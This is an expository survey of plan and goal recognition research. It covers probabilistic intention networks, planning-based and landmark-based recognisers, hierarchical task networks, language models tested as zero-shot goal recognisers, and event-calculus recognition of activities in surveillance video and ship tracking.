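The planner starts from a description of what each animal can do. For instance, singing makes a bird drop whatever it is holding, and the fox can grab only something that nobody else holds. Pereira and Han ask it for plans for food and for territory, the two leading intentions before they added the rule about the tree. Both plans begin with praise, and both fail if the crow declines to sing. If the crow agrees, they continue differently:

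| Intention | Rest of the plan |
|---|---|
| Food | The crow sings, and the fox grabs the cheese and eats it |
| Territory | The crow sings, and the fox approaches and attacks |

The crow can use the plans to work out which observation would be informative. The fox's praise fits both plans, and so would the crow's singing, but the fox's next action would distinguish them. Refusing to sing would be safe but would reveal nothing. Pereira and Han suggest that the crow should instead eat or hide the cheese first, then sing and watch the fox. If the fox approaches, it wants the territory, and the crow can fly away. If the fox does nothing or leaves, it wanted the cheese.

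The second conclusion is less secure than the first, because a fox that only wanted to please the crow might also listen to the song and leave. The crow can ignore this possibility only because its probability in the network is 0.09, and the fox's departure is a reason to raise that figure.

Pereira and Han intend the same method for actions the recogniser could not see. If a plan for a likely intention includes an unobserved step, the recogniser can check whether the agent has already carried it out in secret, or look for its effects. This avoids adding every possible hidden action to the network. The fable, however, involves only a future action, and Pereira and Han leave it to future work to update the network once the recogniser has confirmed a hidden action.

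They apply the network to a more ordinary case in *Elder Care via Intention Recognition and Evolution Prospection* (2009). An elderly man who lives alone is looking for something in his living room, and the recogniser knows whether the light and the television are on. The network gives these probabilities for what he wants to find:

| Light | Television | Book | Drink | Remote control | Light switch |
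|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On or off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| On | Off | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| On | On | 0 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.01 |

Further rules adjust the network to the time and the weather. If the temperature is above 30 degrees, the probability that the man is thirsty rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and if football is on, he is more likely to want to watch television. For the second phase, Pereira and Han assume that the system has a plan library instead of a planner. Once the system has inferred the man's intention, another program suggests how to fulfil it. If he wants a drink, for example, the program will not suggest coffee late at night or if he has high blood pressure.

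The network represents context, whereas WIREC's weights take it into account only through the profile and constraints. The network's numbers are also real probabilities, but as Smith, Belle and Petrick (2022) point out in *Intention Recognition With ProbLog*, the programmer has to set all of them in advance. Some are questionable. For example, the probability that the man wants a book is exactly 0 whenever the television is on, so no further evidence could make the system recognise someone who likes to read with the television on.

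Neither of the two 2009 papers tests the method on recorded behaviour. Smith and colleagues later built a similar recogniser in another probabilistic logic language. In a model of a smart home, it identified the correct intention 75% of the time when it could observe everything. Han and Pereira themselves later developed a recogniser that extends its network as it observes more actions.

Ranking the intentions first means the planner does not have to produce plans for everything an agent might want. However, a mistake in the network can rule out the true intention before planning starts. If the crow wrongly believes that foxes have no use for trees, the recogniser will drop territory from the possible intentions after the first phase and will not identify an approaching fox as something to watch for.

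## Recognition with a planner instead of a plan library, 2009 to 2026

Pereira and Han's recogniser used a planner only after a hand-built network had ranked the intentions. In the same year, *Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) used a planner for the whole task. The designer supplies a model of the available actions, the initial situation and a list of candidate goals. The planner works out the plans, so nobody has to write a plan library.

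The action model is written in STRIPS, a standard language for planning problems. STRIPS describes a situation by listing the fluents that are true. Each action has preconditions, fluents that it makes true, fluents that it makes false, and a cost. The cost of a plan is the total cost of its actions, so if every action has a cost of 1, the lowest-cost plan is the shortest.

The 2009 method keeps a candidate goal if at least one optimal plan for it contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with unobserved actions between them. In one example, an agent starts in room A and may be going to room C, I or K. The observed moves are from A to B and later from F to G. I and K each have a shortest route that includes both moves, but C does not, so the method drops C.

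An action model is also easy to adapt. Suppose a sensor on the space station always detects the oxygen generator starting. The designer can delete the action of starting the generator from the model until the sensor reports it, and the planner will then reject every explanation in which the operator has already done so.

A planner also makes pairs of goals easier to handle, because it can look for a plan that achieves both, including one in which a single action serves both. A library with a separate plan for each goal does not show whether the plans can be combined, because a step in one may undo a condition that the other needs. Ramírez and Geffner show in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (written in 2009, posted in 2016) that a designer can also convert plan libraries into STRIPS models.

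The 2009 method assumes a perfectly rational agent, so it may reject every candidate goal, including the true one, if the agent takes even one unnecessary step.

### From costs to probabilities

Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced this strict test with probabilities. For each candidate goal G, a planner finds the cheapest plan that contains the observations O and the cheapest plan that does not. The difference between their costs determines how probable the observations are if the agent has that goal:

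```
Δ        = cost(G with O) − cost(G without O)

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × Δ))
```

This is a logistic function, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0 as Δ increases. The positive number β sets the scale. Bayes' rule then combines P(O | G) with the prior probability of each goal. With β = 1 and equal priors, two goals might compare as follows:

| Goal | Cost with O | Cost without O | Δ | P(O given the goal) | P(the goal given O) |
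|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | −2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| B | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For goal A, avoiding the observed actions would increase the plan's cost by 2, while for goal B, performing them increases it by 3. The probability of A is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.05), or about 0.95. If β were 0.1, it would be only 0.56, because a low β means that agents often choose higher-cost plans.

Ramírez and Geffner explain why they compare the cost of the cheapest plan that fits the observations with that of the cheapest plan that does not, rather than with that of the cheapest plan overall. Suppose an agent on a grid can move only horizontally or vertically, at a cost of 1 per move, and its first move is up. One possible destination is directly above, and two others are above and to either side. All three have a shortest route that begins with a move up, so a comparison with the cheapest plan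 overall would not separate them. But an agent going straight up would need two extra moves if it began sideways, while an agent going to either side would need none. With β = 1 and equal priors, the destination directly above therefore gets a probability of 0.47, and the others get 0.27 each.

The method can also recognise the goal of an agent that takes an indirect route. In another example, the agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals. Its moves fit no shortest path to any of them, so the 2009 method would reject all six. After six steps, the shortest path to goal A has a length of about 11.2 if it includes the observed moves and 8.1 if it does not. For goal C, the difference is only 0.8. With β = 1, the observed moves have a probability of 0.04 under A and 0.30 under C. By step 11, the recogniser favours only the true goal, E.

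The first of the formula's two assumptions is that agents are nearly optimal, so they are more likely to follow a lower-cost plan than a higher-cost one. The costs therefore have to reflect what matters to the agent. If the model counts only distance, someone who walks home through a park because it is pleasant may seem to be going to a house on the far side. An agent can also take a detour to hide its goal.

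The second assumption is that the best plan of each kind accounts for nearly all the probability. Suppose a goal has four equally good plans and only one contains the observations. If the agent picks among them at random, the observations have a probability of 0.25. The formula gives 0.5 because it counts only one of the three plans that lack the observations.

An ordinary planner can do these calculations without changes to its code. For each observed action, Ramírez and Geffner add to the model a fluent that becomes true once the agent has performed the observed sequence up to that action. They then run the planner twice for each candidate goal, once to achieve the goal with the last of these fluents true and once with it false, so 20 candidate goals require 40 runs.

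They tested three ways of finding the costs on six kinds of problem. One was a puzzle in which the agent stacks lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. The table shows how often the true word was among the recogniser's top-ranked goals, with the average number of goals tied for first place in brackets:

| Actions observed | Optimal planner | Best plans found in 240 seconds | First plans found |
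|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% (6) | 75% (4.75) | 0% (1.67) |
| 50% | 100% (2.23) | 100% (2.23) | 54% (1.23) |
| 100% | 100% (1.13) | 100% (1.13) | 73% (1.07) |

The optimal planner took between 20 and 35 minutes per recognition problem, while the fastest method took 53 seconds. Ramírez and Geffner conclude that the fastest method is not far behind in quality. This holds for their computer-intrusion problems, where it always ranked the true goal first or joint first and took less than 6 seconds. It does not hold for the word puzzle, where many goals have similar plans and small errors in plan cost therefore matter.

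In four of the six kinds of problem, the observed actions also came from optimal plans, which suits a method that expects agents to be nearly optimal. The other two used suboptimal plans but had only two or three candidate goals. In every test, actions always had their expected effects, and both the agent and the recogniser knew the initial situation.

### Landmarks

Recognition takes less computation if it avoids planning for each new set of observations. Ramírez and Geffner had already tried a shortcut of this kind in 2009. It builds one rough plan for each goal and keeps the goals whose plans include the most observed actions. On an earlier set of word puzzles, this took less than 0.4 seconds, compared with about 20 minutes or more for the exact method. Of the goals kept by at least one of the two methods, between 74% and 94% were kept by both.

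*Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (Pereira and Meneguzzi, 2016) used landmarks instead. A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point, or an action that must be taken, to reach the goal. In a kitchen with both a kettle and a stove, having hot water is a landmark for making tea, but switching on the kettle is not, because the cook could use the stove.

The simplest landmark recogniser calculates the fraction of each goal's landmarks that the agent has reached, and chooses the goal with the highest fraction. Suppose making tea has four landmarks: boiling water, fetching a cup, adding tea and pouring the water. Cooking pasta has five, including boiling water but not fetching a cup. If the agent boils water and fetches a cup, tea scores 2/4 and pasta 1/5, so the recogniser chooses tea.

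Finding every landmark can be as hard as planning, but fast methods can find many of them. The recogniser can do this once for each goal before it observes anything, and then it only has to count the landmarks reached. Pereira and Meneguzzi also used landmarks to remove unlikely candidate goals before running a planning-based recogniser on the rest.

They reported that their recogniser was more accurate than the best existing one on all available test sets, and about ten times as fast. In *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning*, Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2019) also found a large gain in speed but claimed less for accuracy, which they found comparable to that of other methods and often higher.

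A recogniser that counts landmarks ignores any observed action that is useful but avoidable. On an open grid, for example, few positions on the way to a destination are landmarks, because an agent can approach it from several directions. A recogniser that compares plan costs can still use the direction of the agent's first steps as evidence.

### Task networks

STRIPS models are flat, since they describe actions but not the larger activities they belong to. Höller, Behnke and colleagues, in *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (2018), brought hierarchy back by using hierarchical task networks (HTNs), which are sets of tasks with constraints on their order. Some tasks are actions the agent can perform directly. The others are abstract, and the planner has to break them down using methods, which are rules that replace a task with a network of smaller ones.

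For example, one method for moving from A to C might be to drive there directly. Another might be to move from A to B and then drive from B to C. Moving from A to B is itself an abstract task, so the planner can apply the methods repeatedly to build a route of any length.

Methods play much the same role as Kautz's decomposition axioms, and giving a task several methods is similar to dividing an activity into kinds. But the actions also have preconditions and effects, as in STRIPS. A plan must therefore both follow the methods and be possible in the current situation.

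A hierarchy can express patterns that a flat model cannot. For instance, it can require a plan to contain equal numbers of two types of action. A flat model cannot keep an unlimited count because it has a fixed number of fluents. Methods are also useful when people know a procedure but not why it works. A designer can write down the steps of a medical treatment that leads to a good outcome without modeling how each step affects the patient.

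To recognise a goal, Höller and colleagues turn the observations into a hierarchical planning problem:

1. They add a new task at the top, with one method for each candidate goal. The planner has to choose one of these goals to begin.
2. They make a marked copy of each observed action. The second copy can occur only after the first, the third only after the second, and so on.
3. They change the methods so that wherever an observed action could occur, the planner can use either the ordinary action or the marked copy.
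4. They add a final action that is possible only after the last marked copy.

Suppose the recogniser sees a cook make noodles and then boil them. The planner must find a meal whose methods allow both actions in that order. If the recogniser has seen every action since the cook started, a further condition rules out any other action before the last observed one. Otherwise, the planner may insert unobserved actions between the two if the methods allow it.

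The third step is unnecessary in a flat model because the planner can use any action whose preconditions are true. A hierarchical planner can use only the actions that its methods lead to, which is why the step is needed there and why a single observed action outside those methods can make the problem unsolvable.

One run of the planner returns both a goal and a plan, however many candidate goals there are. Höller and colleagues tested this on two collections of plans. The Monroe collection covers emergencies such as blocked roads and power cuts, and includes nearly 2,000 specific goals. The Kitchen collection has more than 1,000 combinations of starters, main dishes and desserts. Given every action up to a certain point, the planner solved 84% of the Monroe problems in a median of 43 seconds, and 99% of the Kitchen problems in a median of 3.7 seconds. When the researchers deleted 20% of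 the observations, it solved 61% of the Monroe problems and 85% of the Kitchen problems.

In the solved Monroe problems, the recogniser identified the type of goal after a few actions but often got its details wrong. Even near the end of the plans, it named the exact goal only 86.4% of the time. Höller and colleagues traced many of the errors to the goal of providing temporary heat for a person. The plan restores electricity and turns on the heating where the person is, but no action mentions the person. If two people are in the same place, no recogniser can tell from the actions which one the agent means to help.

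The Kitchen problems are ambiguous for a different reason. A cook who has made a starter and a main dish may have finished or may be about to make a dessert. The planner tends to choose the shorter plan, so it may leave the dessert out.

Hierarchy therefore makes it possible to recognise more complex behaviour, but somebody has to write the methods, which brings back much of the work of building a plan library. Recognition with unrestricted task networks is also undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can always finish and give the right answer. If the planner runs out of time, this does not show that the goal is impossible.

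### Ranking the goals in a hierarchy

The 2018 recogniser returns the first goal for which it finds a plan, without giving its probability. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) added probabilities. PHATT had already combined probabilities with a hierarchy, but without the preconditions and effects of actions.

Zhang and colleagues first give an example in which the shortest plan is misleading. Suppose, with illustrative costs, that goal 1 has two plans, costing 5 and 8, and goal 2 has one, costing 9. The observations fit only the plans that cost 8 and 9. A recogniser that looks for the lowest-cost fitting plan would choose goal 1. But goal 2 is the less surprising explanation, because an agent with goal 1 would normally have followed the plan that costs 5, whereas an agent with goal 2 would have acted as observed.

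The framework models the agent's behaviour in three stages:

1. The agent breaks its goal down into actions by choosing a method for each abstract task. Cheaper methods can have a higher probability.
2. The agent repeatedly picks one of the actions that are currently possible, each with equal probability. This resembles the pending set of Goldman and colleagues, except that an action's preconditions must also be true.
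3. The agent has carried out some unknown part of the plan, and the recogniser has observed some or all of those actions.

In the third stage, the recogniser adds up the probabilities for every point the agent may have reached. This favours short plans. A 9-action plan has ten such points, including the one before the first action, and a 19-action plan has twenty. If all points in a plan are equally likely and the recogniser sees every action, a given number of completed steps is therefore twice as probable under the shorter plan.

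There are too many possible plans to include them all, so Zhang and colleagues use two for each goal, much as Ramírez and Geffner did:

```
             P(best plan that contains O) × P(O | that plan)
P(O | G)  ≈  ───────────────────────────────────────────────
                         P(best plan for G)
```

"Best" here means most probable, but existing planners search for the lowest-cost plan, which may not be the most probable. Planning twice for each of 1,000 meals would also take too long. The program therefore runs the planner to find one goal that fits the observations, removes that goal from the list and repeats this until it has five goals, then ranks only those.

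Zhang and colleagues compared this three-stage model with the 2018 recogniser and with a simpler version that calculates probabilities from plan costs alone. These are the results for the Kitchen problems when the recogniser saw every action up to a given point:

| Share of the plan observed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 recogniser, its only answer correct | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
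| Cost-only version, first choice correct | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.3% |
| Three stages, first choice correct | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Three stages, true goal in the first three | 19.8% | 71.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| True goal among the five candidates | 22.3% | 72.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the improvement when the program may name three goals, but the 2018 recogniser names only one. Judged on its first choice alone, the three-stage model did better than the 2018 recogniser early in the plan and worse from 60% onwards. At 20%, the five candidates seldom included the true goal, so no ranking could have helped much. At 80%, the candidates always included it, but the three-stage model ranked another goal first in about a fifth of cases.

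They attribute the later result to the test plans, which they describe as cost-optimal and so better suited to the other two methods. Höller and colleagues, who created the Kitchen collection, had warned that their planner could produce suboptimal plans. Either way, the plans came from a program, not from people cooking, so the tests cannot show which model fits human behaviour better.

With 20% of the observations missing, the three-stage model's first choice was correct 66.0% of the time at the 80% point, compared with 86.0% for the 2018 recogniser. The ranking also took longer, averaging 23.9 seconds per Kitchen problem instead of 5.1. In the Monroe problems, after a tenth of the plan, the true goal was among the three-stage model's first three choices 65% of the time, while the 2018 recogniser's single answer was correct 30% of the time. Both reached 100% by the 30% point, but Zhang and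 colleagues had left out the problems that took the 2018 recogniser more than 500 seconds.

The researchers also tested how the 2018 recogniser handles a stray action. It correctly identified that a cook was making spaghetti carbonara. When they inserted an action in which the cook added milk to a second pan, it inferred that the cook was also making vanilla pudding. When they instead had the cook add spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation.

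In theory, the new framework can treat such an action as unrelated to the goal and lower the goal's probability without rejecting it. Zhang and colleagues could not test this part because it requires a hierarchical planner that can insert actions from outside the methods, and they did not have one. With the planner they used, an observation that no method can explain still makes the true goal unsolvable.

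### Planner bias in the tests

Most tests of planning-based recognisers also use planners to generate the behaviour to be recognised. A planner produces a plan for a hidden goal, and the researchers delete some of the plan's actions and give the rest to the recogniser. Höller and colleagues saw a risk of bias if the same planner generated and recognised the plans, so they used a different kind of planner to create the Kitchen collection.

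*Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) points out that the standard test sets all come from planners that search forward from the initial situation with similar rules of thumb. These test sets do not systematically include different plans for the same goal, so a recogniser may do well on the plans these planners tend to produce but fail when an agent reaches the same goal another way.

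The study generated five plans for each goal in Ramírez and Geffner's test problems, using a planner that can list several plans for one goal. It then deleted actions from each plan at random and ran the landmark recogniser of Pereira and colleagues on what remained. In one example, the agent was stacking blocks to spell "draw". With half the actions observed, the recogniser identified the word from only one of the five plans.

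The study calls the share of versions that the recogniser solves the Version Coverage Score, which is 0.2 in this example. A designer can then choose how high the score must be before a goal counts as recognised. The table shows the average precision, which is the share of the goals named by the recogniser that were correct, under three requirements:

| Actions observed | At least 1 of 5 versions solved | At least 3 of 5 | All 5 |
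|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 31% | 13% |
| 30% | 78% | 61% | 35% |
| 50% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| 70% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 95% | 93% |

The study also reports accuracy, which changes much less. With 10% of the actions observed, accuracy is 89% when one solved version is enough and 76% when all five are required. Accuracy counts every wrong goal that the recogniser leaves out as a correct classification. If there are 20 candidates and the recogniser names only a single wrong one, it has classified 18 of the 20 correctly, for an accuracy of 90%.

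The results show that when observations are sparse, success on one version of a problem is a poor guide to success on the others. They are weaker evidence that planner bias is the cause, because the versions differ both in the agent's plan and in which actions the researchers happened to delete. When all actions are observed, only the plans differ, and precision falls by just two percentage points between the first requirement and the last.

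The comparison with the old test set has a similar problem. The landmark recogniser was 85% accurate on that set with 10% of the actions observed. The new figure is lower if the recogniser must solve all five versions, but higher if it must solve only one. A direct test of bias would compare the average score per version with the score on the old plans. The study tested only the landmark recogniser, so it is not known whether methods that compare costs are equally sensitive.

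### Language models as recognisers

A language model can read a description of the problem and name a goal without using a planner or landmarks. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) compares four models with the landmark recogniser. "Zero-shot" means the models received no worked examples or extra training. Three of the models are from OpenAI: GPT-4o (2024), the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (2025) and GPT-5.4 (2026). The fourth is Alibaba's small Qwen 3.5-9B (2026). Stronger models have come out since.

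The prompt contained the action model, the initial situation, the candidate goals and the observed actions. Each language model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goals tied for first place and explain its answer. An answer counted as correct if the list included the true goal.

The problems came from four domains: stacking blocks into words, following a student's activities on a campus, delivering packages by truck, and moving containers with dock robots. There were 429 problems at each level of partial observation and 163 with every action observed. Across all four domains, the share of correct answers was:

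| Actions observed | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.8% | 67.3% | 47.3% | 44.3% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 59.4% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 69.0% | 76.7% | 45.5% | 36.4% | 6.8% |
| 70% | 87.4% | 85.5% | 55.0% | 37.5% | 21.2% |
| 100% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 78.5% | 44.8% | 24.5% |

When observations are sparse, GPT-OSS-20B returned more goals than the landmark recogniser, which makes it seem better. With 10% of the actions observed, it returned an average of 4.9 goals out of 14.5, while the landmark recogniser returned 1.3. When the score is divided by the number of goals returned, the landmark recogniser leads by 39.4% to 27.6%. With every action observed, GPT-OSS-20B leads by 94.2% to 89.1%.

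The same problem affects GPT-4o's perfect score on the campus problems. Each campus problem has only two candidate goals, and GPT-4o listed an average of 1.9 of them with 10% of the actions observed. On the dock problems, which have much longer plans, its score fell from 35.7% with 10% of the actions observed to 25.0% with all of them observed. GPT-OSS-20B's score on the dock problems rose from 73.8% to 92.9%, matching the landmark recogniser's score with all actions observed.

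The study concludes that GPT-4o relies on general knowledge of which goals are likely and fails to update on the evidence, while GPT-OSS-20B can combine a growing number of observations. The models' explanations partly support this. GPT-OSS-20B often worked out the state that resulted from the observed actions and counted how many facts matched each goal. GPT-4o sometimes mentioned a relevant block but then ignored it in its scores.

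The models also differed in how much text they generated. GPT-OSS-20B produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. The prompt asked for the explanation after the scores, so a model that did not reason before answering had to score the goals without first working through the actions. The researchers chose this order deliberately and did not test the reverse. Long reasoning did not ensure a usable answer, since Qwen 3.5-9B generated even more text than GPT-OSS-20B and often returned an empty answer.

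The prompt also did not mention that the observations could have gaps. If they show an agent putting down a block but not picking it up, the sequence looks impossible. GPT-OSS-20B once responded to such a gap by giving every goal the same score, and Qwen 3.5-9B sometimes declared the sequence impossible and named no goal. Some of the errors may therefore come from a misunderstanding of the task that one more sentence in the prompt might have prevented.

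The landmark recogniser was the only planning-based method in the comparison, which did not include a recogniser that compares plan costs. It took about 3 seconds per problem on average, compared with 10 for GPT-4o, 16 for GPT-5.4 and around 2 minutes for GPT-OSS-20B, which ran on the researchers' own computer. The study also did not replace the familiar names of blocks and trucks with meaningless ones. Earlier studies had found that language models plan much worse when researchers disguise names in this way, so the models' scores may be lower in domains absent from their training data.

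## Recognising activities with the event calculus, 2009 to 2026

Planning-based recognisers need the agent's actions by name, such as "move from A to B", while a surveillance camera supplies only a series of images. Software can label what each person is doing in each image, but labels such as "walking" and "inactive" are too simple to be steps in most plans. In 2009, Artikis and Paliouras presented a way to combine such labels using the event calculus. Artikis and colleagues then made the program more efficient and tested it in more detail.

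For each video frame, the system's input gives the position of every tracked person or object and one of five short-term activities: walking, running, moving abruptly, being active on the spot, or being inactive. The input also records when tracking of each person or object begins and ends. From these facts, without processing the images itself, the system works out the intervals of five long-term activities: leaving an object, being immobile, meeting, moving together and fighting.

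The designer's rules lead from the simple activities to the complex one, the reverse of Kautz's decomposition axioms. The system can therefore use deduction with negation as failure, without having to choose among competing explanations. Kautz had rejected rules of this kind because, for many activities, nobody can state sufficient conditions. Such conditions are easier to state here because a visible pattern largely defines each activity. For example, two people who walk close to each other are moving together, whatever their reasons.

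### Defining an activity by its start and end

The rules for leaving an object use the initiatedAt and terminatedAt predicates:

```
initiatedAt(leaving_object(P, Obj) = true, T) ←
    happensAt(appear(Obj), T),
    happensAt(inactive(Obj), T),
    holdsAt(close(P, Obj, 30) = true, T),
    holdsAt(person(P) = true, T),
    happensAt(appear(P), T0), T0 < T

terminatedAt(leaving_object(P, Obj) = true, T) ←
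    happensAt(disappear(Obj), T)
```

The number 30 is a distance in pixels. In these videos, a bag has no position of its own while someone carries it, so it "appears" only when that person puts it down. The first rule requires the new object to be inactive and close to a person who appeared earlier. The activity ends when the object disappears, which happens when someone picks it up. Until then, inertia keeps the activity going, even if the person who left the bag has walked away.

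The input does not distinguish people from objects, so the system has to infer which is which. It treats something as a person if it has walked, run, moved abruptly or been active since it first appeared. A person standing still in their first frame could be mistaken for an object, but Artikis and colleagues assume that this never happens.

Meetings and immobility also have start and end conditions. A meeting starts when two people are within 25 pixels of each other, at least one of them is active or inactive, and the other is neither running nor moving abruptly. A person counts as immobile after being inactive for more than 54 frames, or about two seconds. The limit is much longer near a shop, so that the system does not treat browsing as immobility.

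### Defining an activity by combining intervals

For moving together, it is simpler to describe when the activity is going on than to list every way it can start or stop. The system has a predicate for this, holdsFor(F = V, I), in which I is the list of all the intervals during which fluent F continuously has value V. Each interval is as long as possible. A similar predicate, happensFor, gives the intervals of a short-term activity. The definition is a single rule:

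```
holdsFor(moving(P1, P2) = true, I) ←
    holdsFor(close(P1, P2, 34) = true, I1),
    happensFor(walking(P1), I2),
    happensFor(walking(P2), I3),
    intersect_all([I1, I2, I3], I)
```

The last line finds the times that belong to all three lists. Suppose the input for two people, Anna and Ben, gives the following intervals, where each interval includes its first frame but not its last:

| Condition | Frames |
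|---|---|
| Anna is walking | 0 to 100, 140 to 220 |
| Ben is walking | 30 to 180 |
| They are within 34 pixels of each other | 20 to 90, 120 to 200 |
| **Moving together** | **30 to 90, 140 to 180** |

The first period starts when Ben begins to walk and ends when he and Anna move apart. The second starts when Anna walks on after a pause and ends when Ben stops. If the designer had used start and end conditions, they would have needed a separate rule for each of these changes.

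The definition of fighting also subtracts intervals. One person must be moving abruptly within 24 pixels of another, and the system removes any time when the other person is inactive. If Anna moves abruptly from frame 300 to 360, she is within 24 pixels of Ben from 290 to 350, and Ben is inactive from 300 to 310, the system reports a fight from 310 to 350.

These definitions depend on distances, which the system can calculate because it is an ordinary logic program. Artikis and colleagues point out that the Chronicle Recognition System, a well-known alternative, does not allow arithmetic on positions and would need a separate tool for it.

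### The test on surveillance videos

Artikis and colleagues tested the system on 28 videos from the CAVIAR research project, in which actors walk around a public space, meet, fight and leave things behind. The videos total 26,419 frames, or less than 18 minutes at 40 milliseconds per frame. The CAVIAR team had labelled both the short-term and long-term activities by hand. In the results below, recall is the share of labelled activities that the system found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct.

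| Activity | Recall | Precision | Found | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving an object | 0.8 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Moving together | 0.88 | 0.83 | 15 | 2 | 3 |
| Meeting | 0.66 | 0.85 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Immobile | 1 | 0.52 | 9 | 0 | 8 |

The counts are small, so a single error can change a score a lot. The system missed only one object, which was behind a chair, where the annotators had not tracked it. Without that gap in the input, recall would have been 1 instead of 0.8.

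Some errors came from inconsistent labels. The annotators did not always count people who walked close together in the same direction as moving together, so some false alarms may have been reasonable. They also sometimes labelled people who were active on the spot as walking, which made the system miss meetings.

Artikis and colleagues consider the limited set of labels the main cause of error. There was no short-term activity for greeting someone, so they could not define a meeting precisely. A label for leaning towards a chair or the floor, also missing, would have helped prevent the confusion between immobility and standing still that caused all eight false alarms.

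The perfect score for fighting depends on a label that the original videos did not have. The annotators had sometimes labelled people in fights as walking or active, so an earlier version of the system reported that they were moving together or meeting. Artikis and colleagues therefore changed some labels to "abrupt motion" by hand. They chose this label because some existing software could detect abrupt motion, while they knew of none that could detect a greeting. But the result does not show how well the system would recognise fights from the output of real software, because it relies on these manual changes.

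They also set the distances and the 54-frame limit by studying the same videos they used to test the system. The scores therefore show that the rules can describe these videos, but not how well the rules would work with another camera, where 30 pixels might correspond to a different distance. Later researchers added probabilities to deal with unreliable labels and used machine learning to find the rules.

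Even a system with a perfect score would not identify the agent's purpose. It gives the same report whether a traveller forgets a suitcase, leaves it briefly to buy coffee, or abandons it to cause alarm.

### The Run-Time Event Calculus

The system took less than a second to recognise each long-term activity in a typical video, with about 1,800 short-term activities as input. However, it did not store the intervals it computed, so it often recomputed them. It also had no way of discarding old input, which matters when a camera runs all day. *Reactive Reasoning with the Event Calculus* (Artikis, Sergot and Paliouras, 2015) describes the Run-Time Event Calculus (RTEC), a version that addresses both problems.

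RTEC arranges the definitions in levels. The input is at level 0, and a long-term activity defined only from the input is at level 1. Any other activity is one level above the highest activity in its definition. RTEC works through the levels from the bottom up, computing and storing the intervals for each activity. If five definitions use the activity "moving together", RTEC computes its intervals once and looks them up for all five. The levels also rule out circular definitions, such as two activities that each depend on the other.

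RTEC uses a sliding window to limit how much input it processes. At regular query times, it considers only the events from a fixed period before the query. The user chooses the window's length and the time between queries. The window is usually longer than the time between queries, which lets RTEC use reports that arrive late.

Suppose RTEC runs every 5 seconds with a window of 20 seconds. Someone leaves a bag at second 70, and someone picks it up at second 90, but the report of the pickup arrives only at second 97.

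| Query | Window | What RTEC concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Second 95 | After 75, up to 95 | The bag has been unattended since 70 |
| Second 100 | After 80, up to 100 | The bag was unattended from 70 to 90 |

By second 95, the moment when the bag was left is outside the window. RTEC has discarded the original report but kept the starting point of the unfinished interval, so it can still track the bag. At second 100, it recalculates everything inside the window and corrects the end of the interval.

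If the pickup had instead happened at second 79, RTEC would have discarded the late report at second 100 because the pickup fell outside the window, and by inertia it would have kept treating the bag as unattended indefinitely. A longer window makes this mistake less likely but takes more computation. The user can also have RTEC delay its alerts until later input can no longer change them, but a guard who needs to check a bag would probably prefer an early alert that may turn out to be wrong.

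An older program, the Cached Event Calculus, also stored its results, but it traced the consequences of each new event through all the definitions that might depend on it. Artikis and colleagues found it simpler and faster to discard the results within the window and recompute them, although this can repeat a lot of work when little has changed. *Incremental Event Calculus for Run-Time Reasoning* (Tsilionis, Artikis and Paliouras, 2022) describes an incremental version that was faster than RTEC in many practical cases.

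Artikis and colleagues tested RTEC's speed on the CAVIAR data, with queries every 5 seconds and windows of 10 to 110 seconds. To create a heavier load, they made ten copies of the data and gave the people and objects in each copy new names.

| | Original data | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked people and objects | 10 | 100 |
| Pairs to compare | 45 | 4,950 |
| Short-term activities per second | 179 | 1,800 |
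| Short-term activities in the longest window | About 19,000 | About 192,000 |

RTEC kept up with the input in every test, even on a single processor. The second test shows that RTEC can handle many events, but not whether it can handle more varied behaviour, because the copies contain the same staged scenes.

### Monitoring ships

Ships provide a larger and less artificial test. Many carry a transmitter that regularly reports their position, speed and direction through the Automatic Identification System. A recogniser can search these signals for patterns that may interest the authorities.

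*Online Event Recognition from Moving Vessel Trajectories* (2016) describes a system of this kind in which RTEC builds one suspicious activity on another:

1. A communication gap begins when a ship far from any port stops sending signals, and ends when it resumes.
2. A suspicious delay is a gap during which the ship seems to have moved very slowly.
3. A possible rendezvous occurs when two ships in the same area have suspicious delays at the same time.

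To estimate a ship's speed during a gap, the system divides the straight-line distance between its last position before the gap and its first position after it by the time between them. A ship whose signal is lost for six hours and that reappears 12 nautical miles away has an estimated speed of 2 knots. If another ship in the area has a suspicious delay that overlaps the last three of those hours, the system intersects the two intervals and reports a possible rendezvous during those three hours.

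Neither report establishes what happened. A ship may be out of range of a receiving station or have a weak transmitter. It may also have taken a detour at normal speed, which the straight-line estimate would not account for. Because the system has no position for either ship during the gap, it cannot determine exactly where or when they met, or whether they met at all.

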